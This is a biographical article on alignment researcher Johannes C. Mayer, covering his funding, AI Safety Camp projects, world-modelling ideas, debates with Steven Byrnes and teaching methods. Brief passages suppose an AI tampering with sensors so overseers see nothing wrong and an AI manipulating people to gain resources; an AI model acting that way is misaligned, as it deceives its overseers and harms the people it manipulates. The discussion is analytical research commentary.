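# Johannes C. Mayer: career and work in AI alignment

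## From game development to the MATS programme

Johannes C. Mayer is an independent researcher in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their designers intend. They came to it from game development and publish mostly on LessWrong, a public forum for essays on reasoning and AI. In 2025, Mayer led a project at AI Safety Camp, an online research programme. Mayer writes in *Goal* that the project was about how to find algorithms that infer a model of the world.

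Mayer also has a profile on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. The profile lists their location as Germany, their work experience as zero to five years, and says they spend their time "figuring out how intelligence works". Mayer wants to build a system that can carry out a narrow pivotal act, meaning one that ensures nobody builds misaligned AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. Mayer told a web developer they met around a LessWrong gathering in 2024 that they aimed to understand intelligence well enough to build something that could prevent misaligned AI, and to be sure it would not kill us. Mayer calls the field "AGI notkilleveryoneism".

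### The field and its institutions

Much alignment research consists of experiments on existing AI systems. Mayer's interests lie closer to agent foundations, which is theoretical research on what agents, goals and world models are. A world model is a system's internal description of its surroundings, which it uses to predict and plan. One member of Dovetail, a research group in this area, studies how to formalise optimisation and how to identify a system's ontology, roughly the set of concepts into which it divides the world. The case for such work is that researchers must know what it means for a computation to have a goal before they can check an AI's goals. The usual worry is that the theory may never apply to the large neural networks that companies train.

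Dovetail's leader, Alex Altair, has been a MATS scholar and a research lead at AI Safety Camp, and both programmes also feature in Mayer's career. MATS pairs new alignment researchers with mentors. At AI Safety Camp, people propose projects and lead teams of volunteers who work on them. AI Safety Camp (2024) announced its tenth edition as three months of online research, from January to April 2025. Mayer's recommendations for newcomers include the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for technical work.

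### Game development

By their own account, Mayer developed games in Unity, a widely used game engine, before working on alignment. They estimate that they spent 1,000 to 2,000 hours using it, equivalent to six months to a year of full-time work, and they describe themselves as very good at it, though out of practice. They wrote in C#, Unity's scripting language, and for one game learned some GLSL and HLSL, languages for programs that run on a graphics card and compute what appears on the screen. A website shows the games they made. Mayer names no studio or employer, so it is unclear whether this was ever a job.

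The game Mayer most wanted to make would improve on Redstone, the material in *Minecraft* from which players build working circuits. In Mayer's version, a player could build a circuit once and turn it into a single block. Their example is a half-adder, a circuit that adds two binary digits and outputs a sum and a carry. A player would build one, turn it into a block, and place eight of those blocks to add eight-bit numbers. An eight-bit adder actually needs more than eight half-adders, though, because every digit after the first must also add the carry from the one before. Mayer wanted the game partly as a way to learn how computers work by building them.

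Mayer writes that they would probably be developing it if AGI posed no such problem. This is the closest they come to explaining the change of career. They give no date for it and name no person, book or event that brought it about. Their recommended reading doesn't show what led to it, since people often recommend books they read long after making up their minds. The list includes Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, on the dangers of machines that outthink people; the essays and long *Harry Potter* fan fiction of Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder; Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*; and 3Blue1Brown, a video channel that explains mathematics through animation.

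Mayer is frank about the limits of their technical skills. In programming, they claim 500 to 1,500 hours of Python in addition to their C# experience, and "a tiny bit" of Haskell and of Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. In AI, they list the basics of modern machine learning, along with some planning and game trees, which are older, hand-written methods. A game tree lays out the possible moves and replies in a game so that a program can search them. They know less mathematics: the basics of game theory, a bit of analysis and linear algebra, where they describe themselves as "very shaky on foundations still", and a little mathematical logic and type theory.

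This is uneven preparation for someone drawn to agent foundations, because most work in that area is mathematical and Mayer's strength is programming. Mayer was also not a beginner when writing the inventory, which appears beside a passage about GPT-4. OpenAI released that model in March 2023, and by then Mayer had already held a grant for alignment research.

### How the MATS programme worked

In its early years MATS was called SERI MATS, after the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which ran it with the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. One of its early funders was the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports work on the long-run future of humanity. The fund's *April 2023* payout report (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) records a grant of $316,000 to the programme in June 2022. In the report, Caleb Parikh, a manager of the fund, writes that junior researchers had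 had very few ways to try out alignment work. Many of the openings were informal, and some began with a cold email or a meeting at a conference.

That summer's cohort was the first at full scale. It had 31 scholars and seven mentors, according to *Johannes Treutlein*, MATS's profile of a former scholar. The scholars spent five weeks online, then eight weeks in Berkeley, California. The next cohort, in the winter of 2022–23, had 58 participants and 17 mentors, according to MATS, with six weeks online and two months in Berkeley.

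By the summer of 2023 the programme had three phases, described in a call for applications (SERI MATS, 2023). Scholars first trained online for four weeks, at ten hours a week for the first half and forty for the second. The training combined a general alignment curriculum with reading lists from each mentor. Scholars then did two months of full-time research in Berkeley, with a shared office and communal housing. They met their mentor for an hour or two a week, wrote to them more often, and attended two or three seminars or workshops weekly. Stipends had historically been about $6,000 for the training and $16,000 for the research phase. The third phase was an optional four-month extension, which required approval from the scholar's mentor and a funder.

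Each mentor led a stream, a group of scholars working on a particular research agenda. People applied to a stream, and their applications were judged mainly on their research experience and their answers to the mentor's questions, which could be hard. The organisers' ideal applicant had done technical research at roughly postgraduate level, but they urged others to apply too, so a programmer with shaky linear algebra could still be a candidate. That summer, 460 people applied.

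### Wentworth's stream

John Wentworth mentored in the summer 2022 and summer 2023 programmes. His research concerns natural abstraction, the idea that very different minds observing the same world tend to form the same high-level concepts. In September 2022, the Long-Term Future Fund gave him $180,000 for a year's work on applications of this idea.

Wentworth was also interested in how to produce strong researchers, and in *MATS Models* he describes the summer 2022 programme as an opportunity to test his best guesses. He put his scholars in teams of three with fixed roles: a theorist, an experimentalist and a "distillitator". The distillitator was a cross between a facilitator and a distiller, the term in alignment circles for someone who turns research into clear explanation.

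Wentworth derived the arrangement from several models of how research works. The first came from Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology. Crawford's essay *Shuttling Between Science and Invention* describes how the transistor emerged from people repeatedly noticing odd things about semiconductors. A lone theorist may be slow to come across such oddities, and a lone experimenter may find plenty without knowing what to make of them. A team with both can pass the problem back and forth.

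Wentworth connects this to an idea he calls "bits of search". A bit is the amount of information that halves the number of possibilities still open, so ten bits can cut about a thousand candidate explanations down to one. On this view, an experiment is more valuable to a theorist the more guessing it saves. The reasoning is attractive, but one summer with a few small teams was a weak test of it. Wentworth could see whether people were able to work in these roles, but to learn whether the roles made them better researchers, he would have needed to compare them with similar people working without the roles. Mayer later judged that the stream got a lot right but taught only a fraction of the necessary skills.

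### Was Mayer a scholar?

Mayer is reputed to have been one of Wentworth's SERI MATS scholars. The claim is plausible, but the public evidence is indirect.

The MATS alumni page lists Thomas Larsen in Wentworth's stream in the summer of 2022 and in a later cohort under Nate Soares, but no such entry for Mayer has surfaced. Mayer is not among the alumni MATS highlights from the winter 2022–23 cohort, though it picks only three of 58, so the omission means little. Johannes Treutlein, who does have a profile, is a different person and worked under Evan Hubinger. Mayer's own account of their skills and interests doesn't mention the programme, even though they wrote it after both 2022 cohorts had begun.

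The nearest thing to a first-hand statement is an early 2026 comment on a training proposal on Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects. Mayer wrote that Wentworth "got a lot right in his MATS program stream". A former scholar could well write that, but so could someone who had read Wentworth's posts or talked with people he taught, and Mayer does not specify the basis for the comment.

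The scholarship is therefore best treated as a claim attributed to its source, with no cohort or project specified. The published work of Wentworth's known scholars is not evidence of what Mayer did.

### The 2022 grant

Mayer's funding is much better documented. In November 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) awarded Mayer a six-month research stipend of $24,000, which Bergal and colleagues list under Mayer's full name. In an exchange preserved in *All of Johannes C. Mayer's Comments + Replies*, a LessWrong user also quotes the line "I've been funded by LTFF" from Mayer's LinkedIn profile. Bergal and colleagues' table of grants includes a separate award to Matthias Georg Mayer, for the same amount, length and month, for research on how to frame computational systems so that people can find meaningful concepts in them.

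The sum comes to $4,000 a month. Six-month stipends for alignment research varied widely at the time. In June 2022, the fund gave Thomas Kehrenberg $15,000 and Gergely Szucs $70,000. Between January 2022 and April 2023, it accepted about 37 per cent of all applications, or half of those that passed an initial screening.

The grant helps a little to settle the question of MATS. Parikh notes that many of the programme's scholars went on to receive grants from the fund for independent projects, and November 2022 would be a natural time for such a grant to someone who had spent the summer in Berkeley. A comment under the 2023 call for applications adds that Wentworth's scholars had historically needed the fund's money for the extension, though not for the main programme. But the extension described there lasted four months, and Mayer's stipend covered six. The fund also supported many people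 with no connection to MATS. It often noted a connection where there was one, but Mayer's entry has no such note. By contrast, Nicky Pochinkov's grant, from September 2022, was for a "SERI MATS scholar to continue working on theoretical AI alignment research", and Jeremy Gillen's, a month later, was for research begun during the programme.

The project's one-line summary is "Turn intuitions, like goals, wanting, abilities, into concepts applicable to computational systems". The fund explained its reasoning at length for about fifteen grants, but not for this one. The problem is a recognisable one in agent foundations. People say that a chess program wants to win, and they understand each other well enough, but nobody can take an arbitrary program, or the millions of numbers in a neural network, and tell from them whether the system wants anything. A concept that applied to computational systems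 would have to specify what in the computation makes the statement true, so that two researchers who examined the same system would reach the same answer. Until someone supplies such a concept, a requirement such as "this AI must have no goal of deceiving us" is hard to check by looking inside the machine, because it is unclear what to look for.

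## The attempt to design intelligence directly

After the release of GPT-4, Mayer described a wider research programme that includes the notions in their 2022 grant. They list wanting, caring, trying, honesty and deception among the ideas that still lack precise definitions, and argue that each refers to some algorithm running in a human or animal brain. Mayer ultimately wants a watertight case that a particular system is aligned. They think that this requires a deep understanding of the system's algorithms, and that researchers do not yet know exactly what they need to understand.

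### World modelling first

Mayer begins by asking which abilities are so useful that any AGI would have to develop them. Their main example is the ability to build and update a model of the world from any stream of sensory data. The next step is to work out what properties this model would need for an AGI to use it. Mayer would then design an algorithm to produce models with those properties, test it on benchmarks and revise it. They also mention other approaches, such as a "world-model-microscope" that could find the world model inside any system, from a bacterium to a human brain.

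Mayer expects an AGI's model to divide up the world much as human concepts do. This resembles Wentworth's natural abstraction, and it matters because people would find such a model far easier to read. But in a later discussion of neural networks, Mayer expected the internal representations to be strange and alien, even in a network trained on human text, though they added that they had not looked into it. The two expectations are consistent only if the strangeness is in how a network stores its concepts, not in the concepts themselves.

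A usable model should also avoid repetition. Suppose the world contains two identical agents. A model could describe each one in full, or describe the agent once and refer to that description twice, as a programmer writes a function once and calls it in two places. If the description takes A bits and each reference takes r bits, the total falls from 2A to A + 2r. For a description of a million bits and references of 20 bits, that is 1,000,040 bits instead of two million.

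Solomonoff induction already favours this kind of saving. This idealised prediction method considers every program consistent with the data so far and gives a program of L bits a weight of 2<sup>−L</sup>, so each extra bit halves the weight. No computer can carry it out in full. Mayer also wants world models to always have a similar structure, so that anyone who has learned how they are organised needs to study only the content.

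Mayer also points out that Solomonoff induction doesn't specify what to leave out when memory is limited. In their example, the ideal predictor would end up with a program that predicts everything about a gun, including how a banana stuffed into the muzzle would splatter when someone fired it. A system with only n bits of memory would do better to remember that guns can kill. Mayer suggests keeping the information that gives the system the most power, meaning the ability to reach the greatest number of states of the world. This depends heavily on what counts as a state. If every arrangement of banana pulp is a separate state, the splatter matters, so the rule requires first deciding which differences are important. The rule would also select for power, which is a concern in a safety project.

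Mayer uses a thought experiment to explain why he cares so much about internal structure. In it, an AGI runs in the cloud under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. Someone who watched the AGI for long enough might predict it well by treating it as an expected utility maximiser, an agent that picks whichever action scores best on average by its own measure of value. But however closely they examined the encrypted computation, they could not work out what to change to make the AGI aligned. Mayer concludes that the utility model is useful but incomplete. That seems right, though the example applies less to training, which changes the behaviour of networks whose weights nobody can interpret.

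### A shelved idea for neural networks

Mayer also considered studying existing neural networks by turning them into pictures. Reverse engineers, who work out what a program does without its source code, sometimes do this with a file's raw bytes. Machine code, PDF documents and plain text each produce a typical pattern, so someone who has seen a few examples can recognise an unlabelled file's type at a glance. Mayer hoped that similar pictures of a network would show whether it was modelling other agents, running a search or computing something related to deception.

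They expected a naive version to fail, because many different sets of weights can carry out the same computation. In a network with two inputs and a hidden layer of three neurons, A, B and C, rearranging the neurons with their connections attached does not change the output. There are 3! = 6 possible orders, and for 100 neurons there are about 9 × 10<sup>157</sup>. Mayer suggested modifying the training so that each layer sorts its neurons by the sum of their input weights. If A has input weights of 1 and 2, B has −1 and 1, and C has 4 and −2, the sums are 3, 0 and 2, so the order is B, C, A wherever the neurons started.

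Mayer does not discuss a complication with rectified linear units (ReLUs), a common type of neuron. A ReLU outputs its total input if that is positive, and zero otherwise. Dividing A's input weights and its bias (a constant added to the input) by three therefore divides its output by three, and multiplying its outgoing weights by three cancels the change. A's input weights are now 1/3 and 2/3, which add to 1. The network still computes the same function, but the sorted order is now B, A, C.

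A fairly simple fix for this is to scale every neuron's input weights to the same overall length before sorting. A harder problem is that two networks can reach the same answers by different algorithms, and then no sorting rule will make their pictures match. Mayer shelved the project.

### The Science Algorithm

Mayer's first known project at AI Safety Camp was The Science Algorithm, at the ninth edition in early 2024. They posted the proposal on 13 November 2023, according to LessWrong's *AI Safety Camp* page. AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* reports that the camp had 159 participants and two staff. No mention of Mayer has been found in AI Safety Camp's (2023) descriptions of the previous edition's teams.

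Nicky Pochinkov's *AISC 2024* (2023) summarises the proposal. In deep learning, a simple program called stochastic gradient descent (SGD) searches a huge space of other programs by repeatedly making small adjustments to a network's weights to reduce its errors. Each setting of the weights amounts to a program, and the one SGD finds is neither simple nor understandable. Mayer wanted to skip the search and write the final program by hand, as a programmer can write quicksort, a short and well-understood method of sorting a list. The program would never modify itself and would be capable of a pivotal act.

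Mayer has complained that people misunderstand the term "pivotal act". Two prominent researchers told Mayer that they disliked pivotal acts, and Mayer thought both were picturing a powerful AI let loose to take over the world. Mayer defines a pivotal act only by its outcome, so eating ten bananas in sixty seconds would count if it stopped everyone from deploying misaligned AGI. But Mayer admits that many of the possible acts might look like taking over the world, so critics can accept the definition and still object to many of the acts it covers.

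The project's most concrete result is a post on planning, *Vector Planning in a Lattice Graph*. Mayer links to it in his note on the team's ten-minute talk, *The Science Algorithm AISC 2024 Final Presentation* (2024), and says the talk covers a tiny part of three months' work. The post uses the example of someone trying to reach a sandwich. Each point in a grid represents a state of the world, and each line between points represents a possible move. Breadth-first search, a standard method, checks every point one step away, then every point two steps away, and so on until it finds the sandwich.

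This works well on a small grid, but a grid with 100 dimensions and ten points along each side has 10<sup>100</sup> points. A computer that checked a billion points every second would need about 3 × 10<sup>83</sup> years to check them all, although the shortest route is never longer than 900 steps.

Mayer's alternative uses coordinates. Subtracting the start from the goal takes only 100 subtractions and gives an arrow pointing to the sandwich. The planner takes the move that lines up best with the arrow, updates the arrow and repeats. This is very fast, but it assumes the planner already has the coordinates, and Mayer lists how to get them as an open problem. The whole grid is too large for a computer to store, and finding coordinates for even a smaller grid is not trivial if the moves have no labels.

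One commenter replied that a planner needs coordinates for only a few points and claimed to have an efficient way to find them, though only for regular grids like this one. Mayer did not see how the proposal avoided assuming the answer. The method would also need changes for a world with obstacles, since a planner that always heads straight for the goal can get stuck behind a wall. The post gives a clear example of how a good world model reduces the computation needed for planning, but it does not explain how a system could learn such a model.

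### Funding after the first camp

In May 2024 Mayer appealed for money in *Fund me please*. They wanted to pay a collaborator from the camp, identified by the pseudonym Bob, ideally $90,000 a year. Mayer also recalls in the appeal that Wentworth "would eat with us" during SERI MATS, which is better first-hand evidence for the MATS scholarship than Mayer's later comment on Manifund.

Mayer had no finished research to show. Instead they offered whiteboards, a research log and 61 hours of video recordings, which they had not put online. The whiteboards covered topics such as program search, planning backwards from a goal and how to infer a world model. Mayer contrasted this with the games they had made in small teams over three years, which anyone could see worked. They thought a video of an algorithm that learned *Minecraft* from scratch in a few days, without neural networks, would persuade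 funders just as easily. But they had no such algorithm and would not have wanted to publicise one. The work is hard for outsiders to judge because Mayer would be most reluctant to share the most convincing results.

Several people had told Mayer that grantmakers dislike projects that try to figure out intelligence. Mayer guessed that funders think the problem is too hard and that a solution would take too long to matter. There is no sign that anyone funded Bob. The 2022 stipend from the Long-Term Future Fund is the only known grant to Mayer, and Mayer's Manifund account shows no grants received.

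### Understand Intelligence

Mayer returned to AI Safety Camp for its tenth edition in 2025 with a project called Understand Intelligence, which the camp listed as number 17, under agent foundations. The plan was much the same as before. The team would design the algorithms that infer a world model, and those algorithms would stay fixed while the model changed as the system learned. That should make the system easier to reason about, because whatever researchers established about the algorithms would remain true, whereas it might not in a system that rewrites its own code.

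The team's immediate question was how to find two kinds of structure. The first is in how the world changes from one state to the next. "Grab object", for example, is a high-level action that stands for a long series of small movements, and a planner that uses it needs to consider far fewer steps. The second is within a single state, where a concept such as "tree" groups many details into one thing.

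Once the system worked, Mayer would align it to a narrow but pivotal task, such as uploading a human (copying a person's mind into a computer). The proposal does not explain how this would stop others from building misaligned AGI. Elsewhere Mayer suggests that an uploaded person would be a "speed superintelligence", a human mind running much faster than a biological one, and might save the world that way. The proposal describes the whole problem as very hard but almost certainly solvable.

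The published result is much more modest. AI Safety Camp (2025) describes it in one sentence as conceptual and theoretical progress on modelling and learning patterns efficiently in simple but open-ended computable environments. It mentions no paper, algorithm or test. It lists the team as "Johannes G. Mayer", Gustaf Graf and Negar Arj. The "G" is almost certainly an error for "C", since the project's announcement names Johannes C. Mayer as its leader. The mistake may have come from the next project on the original list, which belonged to Matthias G. Mayer. It is unclear whether Johannes Mayer took part in the eleventh camp.

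### Would a designed system be easier to understand?

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who draws on neuroscience, wrote the longest criticism of the project under Mayer's announcement. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes his view that the brain has a learning part, which models the world and makes plans, and a steering part, which teaches the learning part. Mayer's project was mostly about the learning part.

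Byrnes argued that the project is hopelessly impractical if programmers have to write in every fact, such as that tires are black. If the system learns the facts for itself, he added, it will end up with a giant store of statements like "ENTITY 92852384 implies ENTITY 8593483 with probability 0.36", and the AI's goals would then refer to things that nobody can interpret.

Mayer chose the second option and said that even such a store would be a lot of progress, because researchers do not understand the internal structures of neural networks. Mayer also thought general rules could make a learned model easier to read, just as C programs become clearer when programmers avoid the "goto" command, which jumps to another part of the program.

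Byrnes cited a post in which Wentworth argued that deep learning systems are no less interpretable than systems built from logic or probability. Mayer replied that the post contained only true statements but implied a conclusion that was "totally wrong". Their counterexample was modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour dial. The obvious program adds the numbers and takes the remainder after dividing by twelve. A neural network trained on such sums can instead learn a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as waves or rotations. In a simplified version, 9 becomes a turn of 270 degrees and 5 a turn of 150. These add up to 420 degrees, a full circle plus 60 degrees, which is 2 on the dial. Mayer argued that this method would be harder to follow than the obvious one even if someone wrote it neatly in Python.

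Byrnes argued that the example was unrepresentative because the Python program has no unlabelled parameters, and no AGI could do anything useful in the real world without them. He proposed a fairer comparison, between an image classifier with 100 million weights and one made of five million lines of Python with a million meaningless variable names. He said the second is only slightly easier to understand. This is a good reply about the world model, since most of its complexity comes from the world. Mayer's example still shows that two programs can do the same job and differ greatly in clarity, which matters for the parts that people write.

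Byrnes added that current AI already has the division Mayer wanted. People wrote and understand the code that trains a language model and the code that runs it, but they don't understand the weights. Another commenter suggested that Mayer's approach might differ because people who designed the search process themselves might be able to point it at any goal they chose, whereas training produces search processes that nobody understands, with goals already built in. The reply was that this would be an advance but would not guarantee that the system behaved predictably in new situations.

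Wentworth also wants to understand how minds work, but his plan doesn't require building one by hand. As he restates it in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), researchers should first clear up their confusion about agency and abstraction well enough to make interpretability reliable. They could then look through an AI's concepts for a good goal and redirect its search towards that goal.

### Would it make AGI safer?

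Mayer argued that an unreadable world model would be acceptable if its designers could control the code that generated it. For example, they might write an algorithm that found the minimum set of concepts needed for a task, leaving the AI unable to think about manipulating people. Byrnes doubted that this would work even for a task like designing a better solar cell, because the best way to do that involves getting more resources for experiments, and manipulating people is one way to get them. He also argued that an algorithm that can learn about cars from observing a street will learn about humans too.

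Mayer also suggested limiting how far ahead the system could search. Byrnes answered that nobody knows at what depth dangerous plans begin, and that some may be simpler than the intended ones. He compared Mayer's hopes to those of someone who doesn't understand string theory but expects that learning it would show them how to build a perpetual motion machine. General principles rule out such a machine whatever the details of the theory. The comparison is too strong, because nobody has proved that alignment is impossible. But Mayer had not identified a property that would make a world model safe, and he admitted that he had not identified the property that would keep dangerous minds out of it.

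Success could be dangerous. Byrnes expected a designed AGI to need far less computing power than a neural network, probably by orders of magnitude, and thought AGI might be possible on a single consumer graphics card. Governments would find it much harder to control AGI that so many people could run. Mayer agreed and said they would try very hard not to leak the code. In another exchange, Mayer said it would be best not to run it at all before knowing how to steer it. But secrecy would not stop other people from finding the same algorithms, and more people could try if the approach needed little hardware.

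Byrnes also remarked that language models might plateau, in which case it would hardly matter that Mayer's system was easier to read. Language models kept improving after the exchange, so the comparison with them is still relevant, but a small team has less time to design an alternative.

Charlie Steiner, another commenter, worried that the project would advance capabilities now and leave alignment for later. Mayer conceded that solving alignment first might be safer if the world could coordinate, but he decided against it mainly because he thought it would take too long.

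Thane Ruthenis questioned whether the reverse order was possible. He argued that to keep an intelligent system on target as it learns, people must know how it will change, which requires a theory of how intelligent systems work. A complete theory of alignment would therefore be easy to turn into a recipe for AGI. Mayer thought this might be true of the full solution but not of every part of it, and gave the example of the stop button problem, which asks how to build an AI that lets people switch it off. Mayer said that solving this problem would reveal less about how to build an AGI than working out how to learn a world model of *Minecraft*. Ruthenis agreed that some parts of a solution might reveal little about the rest.

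That concession also supports Byrnes's position, because he wanted researchers to work on those safer parts. He suggested they assume a familiar kind of world model, such as a Bayes net (a diagram of how the probability of each fact depends on other facts), and think about alignment from there. Mayer answered that studying alignment problems in isolation does not build the most useful understanding of intelligence, and compared it to studying a modern memory chip before learning how a computer's basic circuits work. As evidence, Mayer said the project had made a couple of approaches to alignment seem obvious to them, but did not say what these were.

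## How Mayer works and teaches research

Mayer also prefers to start from the basics when studying. Since about 2024 they have described several working methods in LessWrong comments, mostly in passing. Mayer has not tested any of these methods, but usually gives a reason for each and sometimes admits a drawback.

### Working on unsolved problems

In the autumn of 2024 Mayer urged other researchers to keep a research log, meaning a record of their attempts at an unsolved problem rather than notes on a textbook. Mayer writes that people working on such a problem are probably wrong even about what the problem is. Their ideas are also still rough, which makes them easy to forget.

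Mayer most often forgot why a task had seemed worth doing. They would get sidetracked, notice that the new work was of little use, and switch to something completely different. Later they would realise that the original reason had been good and that they should have gone back only a step or two. For example, a programmer might build a small grid world to learn how a map reduces the computation needed for planning, then spend a week making the grid draw faster. When the programmer decides that the faster drawing is pointless, the whole grid world may seem pointless too, unless they wrote in the log what it was for.

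A log takes time to write, and it helps only if its author goes back to read it. One user who posts research notes on a website supported the idea but admitted to stopping for several months while preparing a conference paper. Another asked whether a general method could exist for problems of this kind. Mayer appears to have answered by linking to one, which they called a small piece of what they do. Mayer added that they had probably not yet figured out many important things about method.

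Mayer also uses confusion as a guide to what to think about next. Being confused feels like doing something wrong, so people tend to stop, but it also shows them where their understanding is incomplete. Mayer therefore recommends learning to notice even slight confusion. Deciding which confusion to pursue is difficult. In Mayer's example, someone might wonder why there is so much lightning but gain little from the answer. The method depends on a sense of which questions matter, and beginners are the least likely to have one. A reader replied that people can also learn in very small steps if somebody prepares the steps for them. In alignment, nobody knows the whole route well enough to prepare such steps.

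### Learning what others already know

Mayer learns established subjects mainly by trying to write the textbook. They take a topic such as information theory, work it out for themselves, and look at existing material only when they are really stuck.

A person doing this for information theory might begin by asking how much they learn when an event of probability p happens. For two independent events, such as two coin tosses, the amounts should add, but the probabilities multiply. The measure must therefore turn multiplication into addition, as a logarithm does. Using −log<sub>2</sub> p gives one bit for a single head (probability 1/2) and three bits for three heads in a row (probability 1/8). Working this out might take a beginner an afternoon, much longer than reading the one-paragraph explanation in a textbook.

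Mayer tries to solve problems before reading the solutions, because problems that are hard but not extremely hard are good training and reading the solution spoils them. Mayer argues that someone who has read all the textbooks has only very hard problems left to practise on. But there are more textbooks than anyone can read, so a student could read some and save others for practice. Mayer admits that the method is very slow and that they probably use it too much, which is a considerable drawback for someone with so much mathematics still to learn.

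Mayer also learned established material by talking to language models, and by late 2024 Mayer estimated that these conversations totaled about 200,000 words. Mayer would ask a model for an explanation, open a separate branch of the conversation for each question it raised, and then explain the concept back so that the model could correct any mistakes. Branching saved money and kept the relevant text close together, but Mayer had not checked whether it improved the answers.

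Mayer's sample conversation is about a barrel shifter, a circuit that moves the digits of a binary number a chosen number of places. For 64-bit numbers it has six stages, which shift by 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 places, and the circuit can switch each stage on or off. To shift by 13, it switches on the stages for 8, 4 and 1. Mayer explained the principle correctly but added that the design needed 64<sup>6</sup> gates (about 69 billion) instead of 64<sup>64</sup>. Each stage needs about 64 switches, one for each digit, so the circuit needs about 64 × 6 = 384. Mayer probably meant to multiply, since they also mention 64 gates per stage. The model told them they had got the concept, but a good tutor would also have pointed out the slip.

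Mayer's impression was that the model caught mistakes more often than not. This is hard to judge during the conversation, because students usually don't notice the mistakes that go uncorrected. When another user asked whether Mayer had ever made a mistake on purpose to see what would happen, Mayer replied that the user could easily run the test themselves.

Mayer wrote most of their own code, asked the models only for snippets, and found about half of the output wrong. The answers were much worse for less common programming languages. One answer wrongly attributed a bug to a valid variable name. Mayer still found the conversations extremely valuable, mainly because they brought up existing ideas that Mayer had not come across. Mayer preferred GPT-4o to GPT-3 for this purpose and had barely tested o1, then OpenAI's new reasoning model, because it was so expensive. These comments describe the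 models of about late 2024 and may not apply to later models or to how Mayer uses them.

### The argument about physicists

In late December 2024 Mayer posted an explanation of why physicists are good at solving hard problems. He wrote that physicists have to make models that predict the real world, whereas a mathematician can verify a proof and still spend years on something useless. Making these models takes mathematics and often simulations, which require good algorithms and decent programming.

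Mayer thinks the main advantage is that physicists cannot conclude that a problem has no answer. Whatever they are studying already works somehow, so if their model fails, they have not found the right one yet. Mayer suggests this trains them not to give up. Mayer considers that the most important cognitive skill, well ahead of any particular technical knowledge, because people who refuse to give up on an important problem will end up learning whatever it requires.

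Mayer says they have never studied physics extensively and had thought about the question for 30 minutes. They offer no evidence that physicists do better than other people on hard problems outside physics. If physicists do better, this may be because physics attracts people who already like hard problems.

The reasoning also has a gap, because a thing can exist without having a model simple enough for people to find or use. Meteorologists know a lot about the equations that govern the atmosphere, but they cannot forecast a particular day's weather two months ahead because small measurement errors grow too quickly. Confidence that an answer exists can also keep someone pursuing the wrong approach. Albert Einstein spent about three decades looking for a unified theory of gravity and electromagnetism and never found one.

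The argument supports only part of Mayer's own research. Human brains exist, so there must be some way for matter to produce intelligence, and a researcher who has failed to find it has a reason to keep trying. But nobody has an example of a superhuman AI that reliably does what its designers intend, so there is no similar evidence that alignment is possible, let alone that one person can work it out in time.

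Mayer is less stubborn about individual attempts. In one LessWrong exercise, people plan how to solve a level of a puzzle game before they move. The author let anyone who had failed three times solve the level however they liked. Mayer suggested they instead play around only until they learned something that would improve their plans, then go back to planning. The author agreed that this was better for people who had the time.

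### Teaching and recruiting

Mayer tries to teach this kind of persistence, and describes how in a reply to Wentworth's essay *The Field of AI Alignment*, which discusses why newcomers drift towards easy problems. Wentworth imagines a researcher, Carol, who is trying to get an AI to reveal what it knows. She realises the AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, so that nothing would look wrong. She wonders whether there is a solution that does not rely on the sensors. Her thoughts hit a "blank wall", and within seconds she has gone back to easier problems.

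Mayer sometimes leads students to such a wall on purpose. Mayer asks them to do all their thinking out loud, so it is obvious when someone runs out of things they already knew and goes quiet. Mayer then usually has to tell them that they are doing great and should not change the subject. Someone working alone can do something similar by writing down easy ideas until none are left. According to Mayer, students who keep staring at the wall often have ideas good enough that Mayer wants to write them down.

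Mayer bases this on about ten hours of teaching, and does not say how many people they taught or whether any of the ideas led to useful results. A student's silence is also hard to interpret, since the student may be tired, embarrassed or lost. Most students got stuck earlier than Carol, before they noticed the hard part of the problem.

Mayer also offered to watch a LessWrong user, Knight Lee, do research and subtly steer them as they worked. Lee, who had asked whether their projects were a good use of time, accepted. It is unclear whether they met.

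On the Effective Altruism Forum, Mayer offers feedback on technical alignment ideas and asks to meet technically inclined people who might want to work with them. Mayer's best-documented success was the web developer from the 2024 LessWrong Community Weekend. The developer had never considered working on alignment, and on the way from the venue to the train station Mayer said that now was the perfect time to start. The developer asked what Mayer did all day, questioned whether the methods were any good, and thought about how to improve them. By the time Mayer told the story, the two had worked together for perhaps 50 hours, and the developer was better than Mayer at certain programming tasks.

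Mayer says most chance meetings lead to nothing, and advises asking what the other person does and then immediately describing your own work, which quickly filters out anyone who is not interested. They warn against opening with the likely destruction of the world, because in their experience this makes people feel awkward. Filtering this quickly saves time, but it may also lose people who would have become interested more slowly.

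### The Ambitious AI Alignment Seminar

In early 2026 Mayer commented on a much larger teaching project, listed on Mayer's profile as the Ambitious AI Alignment Seminar. Its organisers were seeking money on Manifund with the proposal *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026). The seminar would bring about 35 people, with no background in AI safety required, to a chateau in the Czech countryside. They would spend a week getting to know one another and the basic material, then work in groups of three to five and finish with presentations. The seminar would cost $179,520. With about $1.6 million in total, the organisers could also support around ten participants for another eleven months.

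Mayer's first comment on Manifund dates from January or early February, as the site shows only a comment's approximate age. In it, Mayer objected that the organisers seemed to have no model of how to make people good at alignment research. Mayer took "deep technical engagement" to mean studying existing literature, which was roughly right. One of the organisers, plex, told another commenter that the seminar was much more about gaining existing knowledge than producing anything new.

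Mayer did not expect this to work reliably, because nobody yet has a good model of the alignment problem. Researchers have to notice their confusion and keep going when there is no obvious next step. When Mayer had tried to teach this, the main problem was getting people to seriously try. Some got distracted by an appealing problem they could solve but that didn't matter much. Others studied mathematics, Vanessa Kosoy's theoretical work or the Sequences, a long series of essays by Yudkowsky. Mayer has nothing against such study in itself but thinks these students used it as an escape, because a subject like linear algebra may be hard but the path through it is clear.

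Mayer still expected the project to do good, all else being equal, but would have been much more excited if the organisers had explained which mental procedures alignment research requires and how to train people in them. Mayer said their own short list probably left out many important skills.

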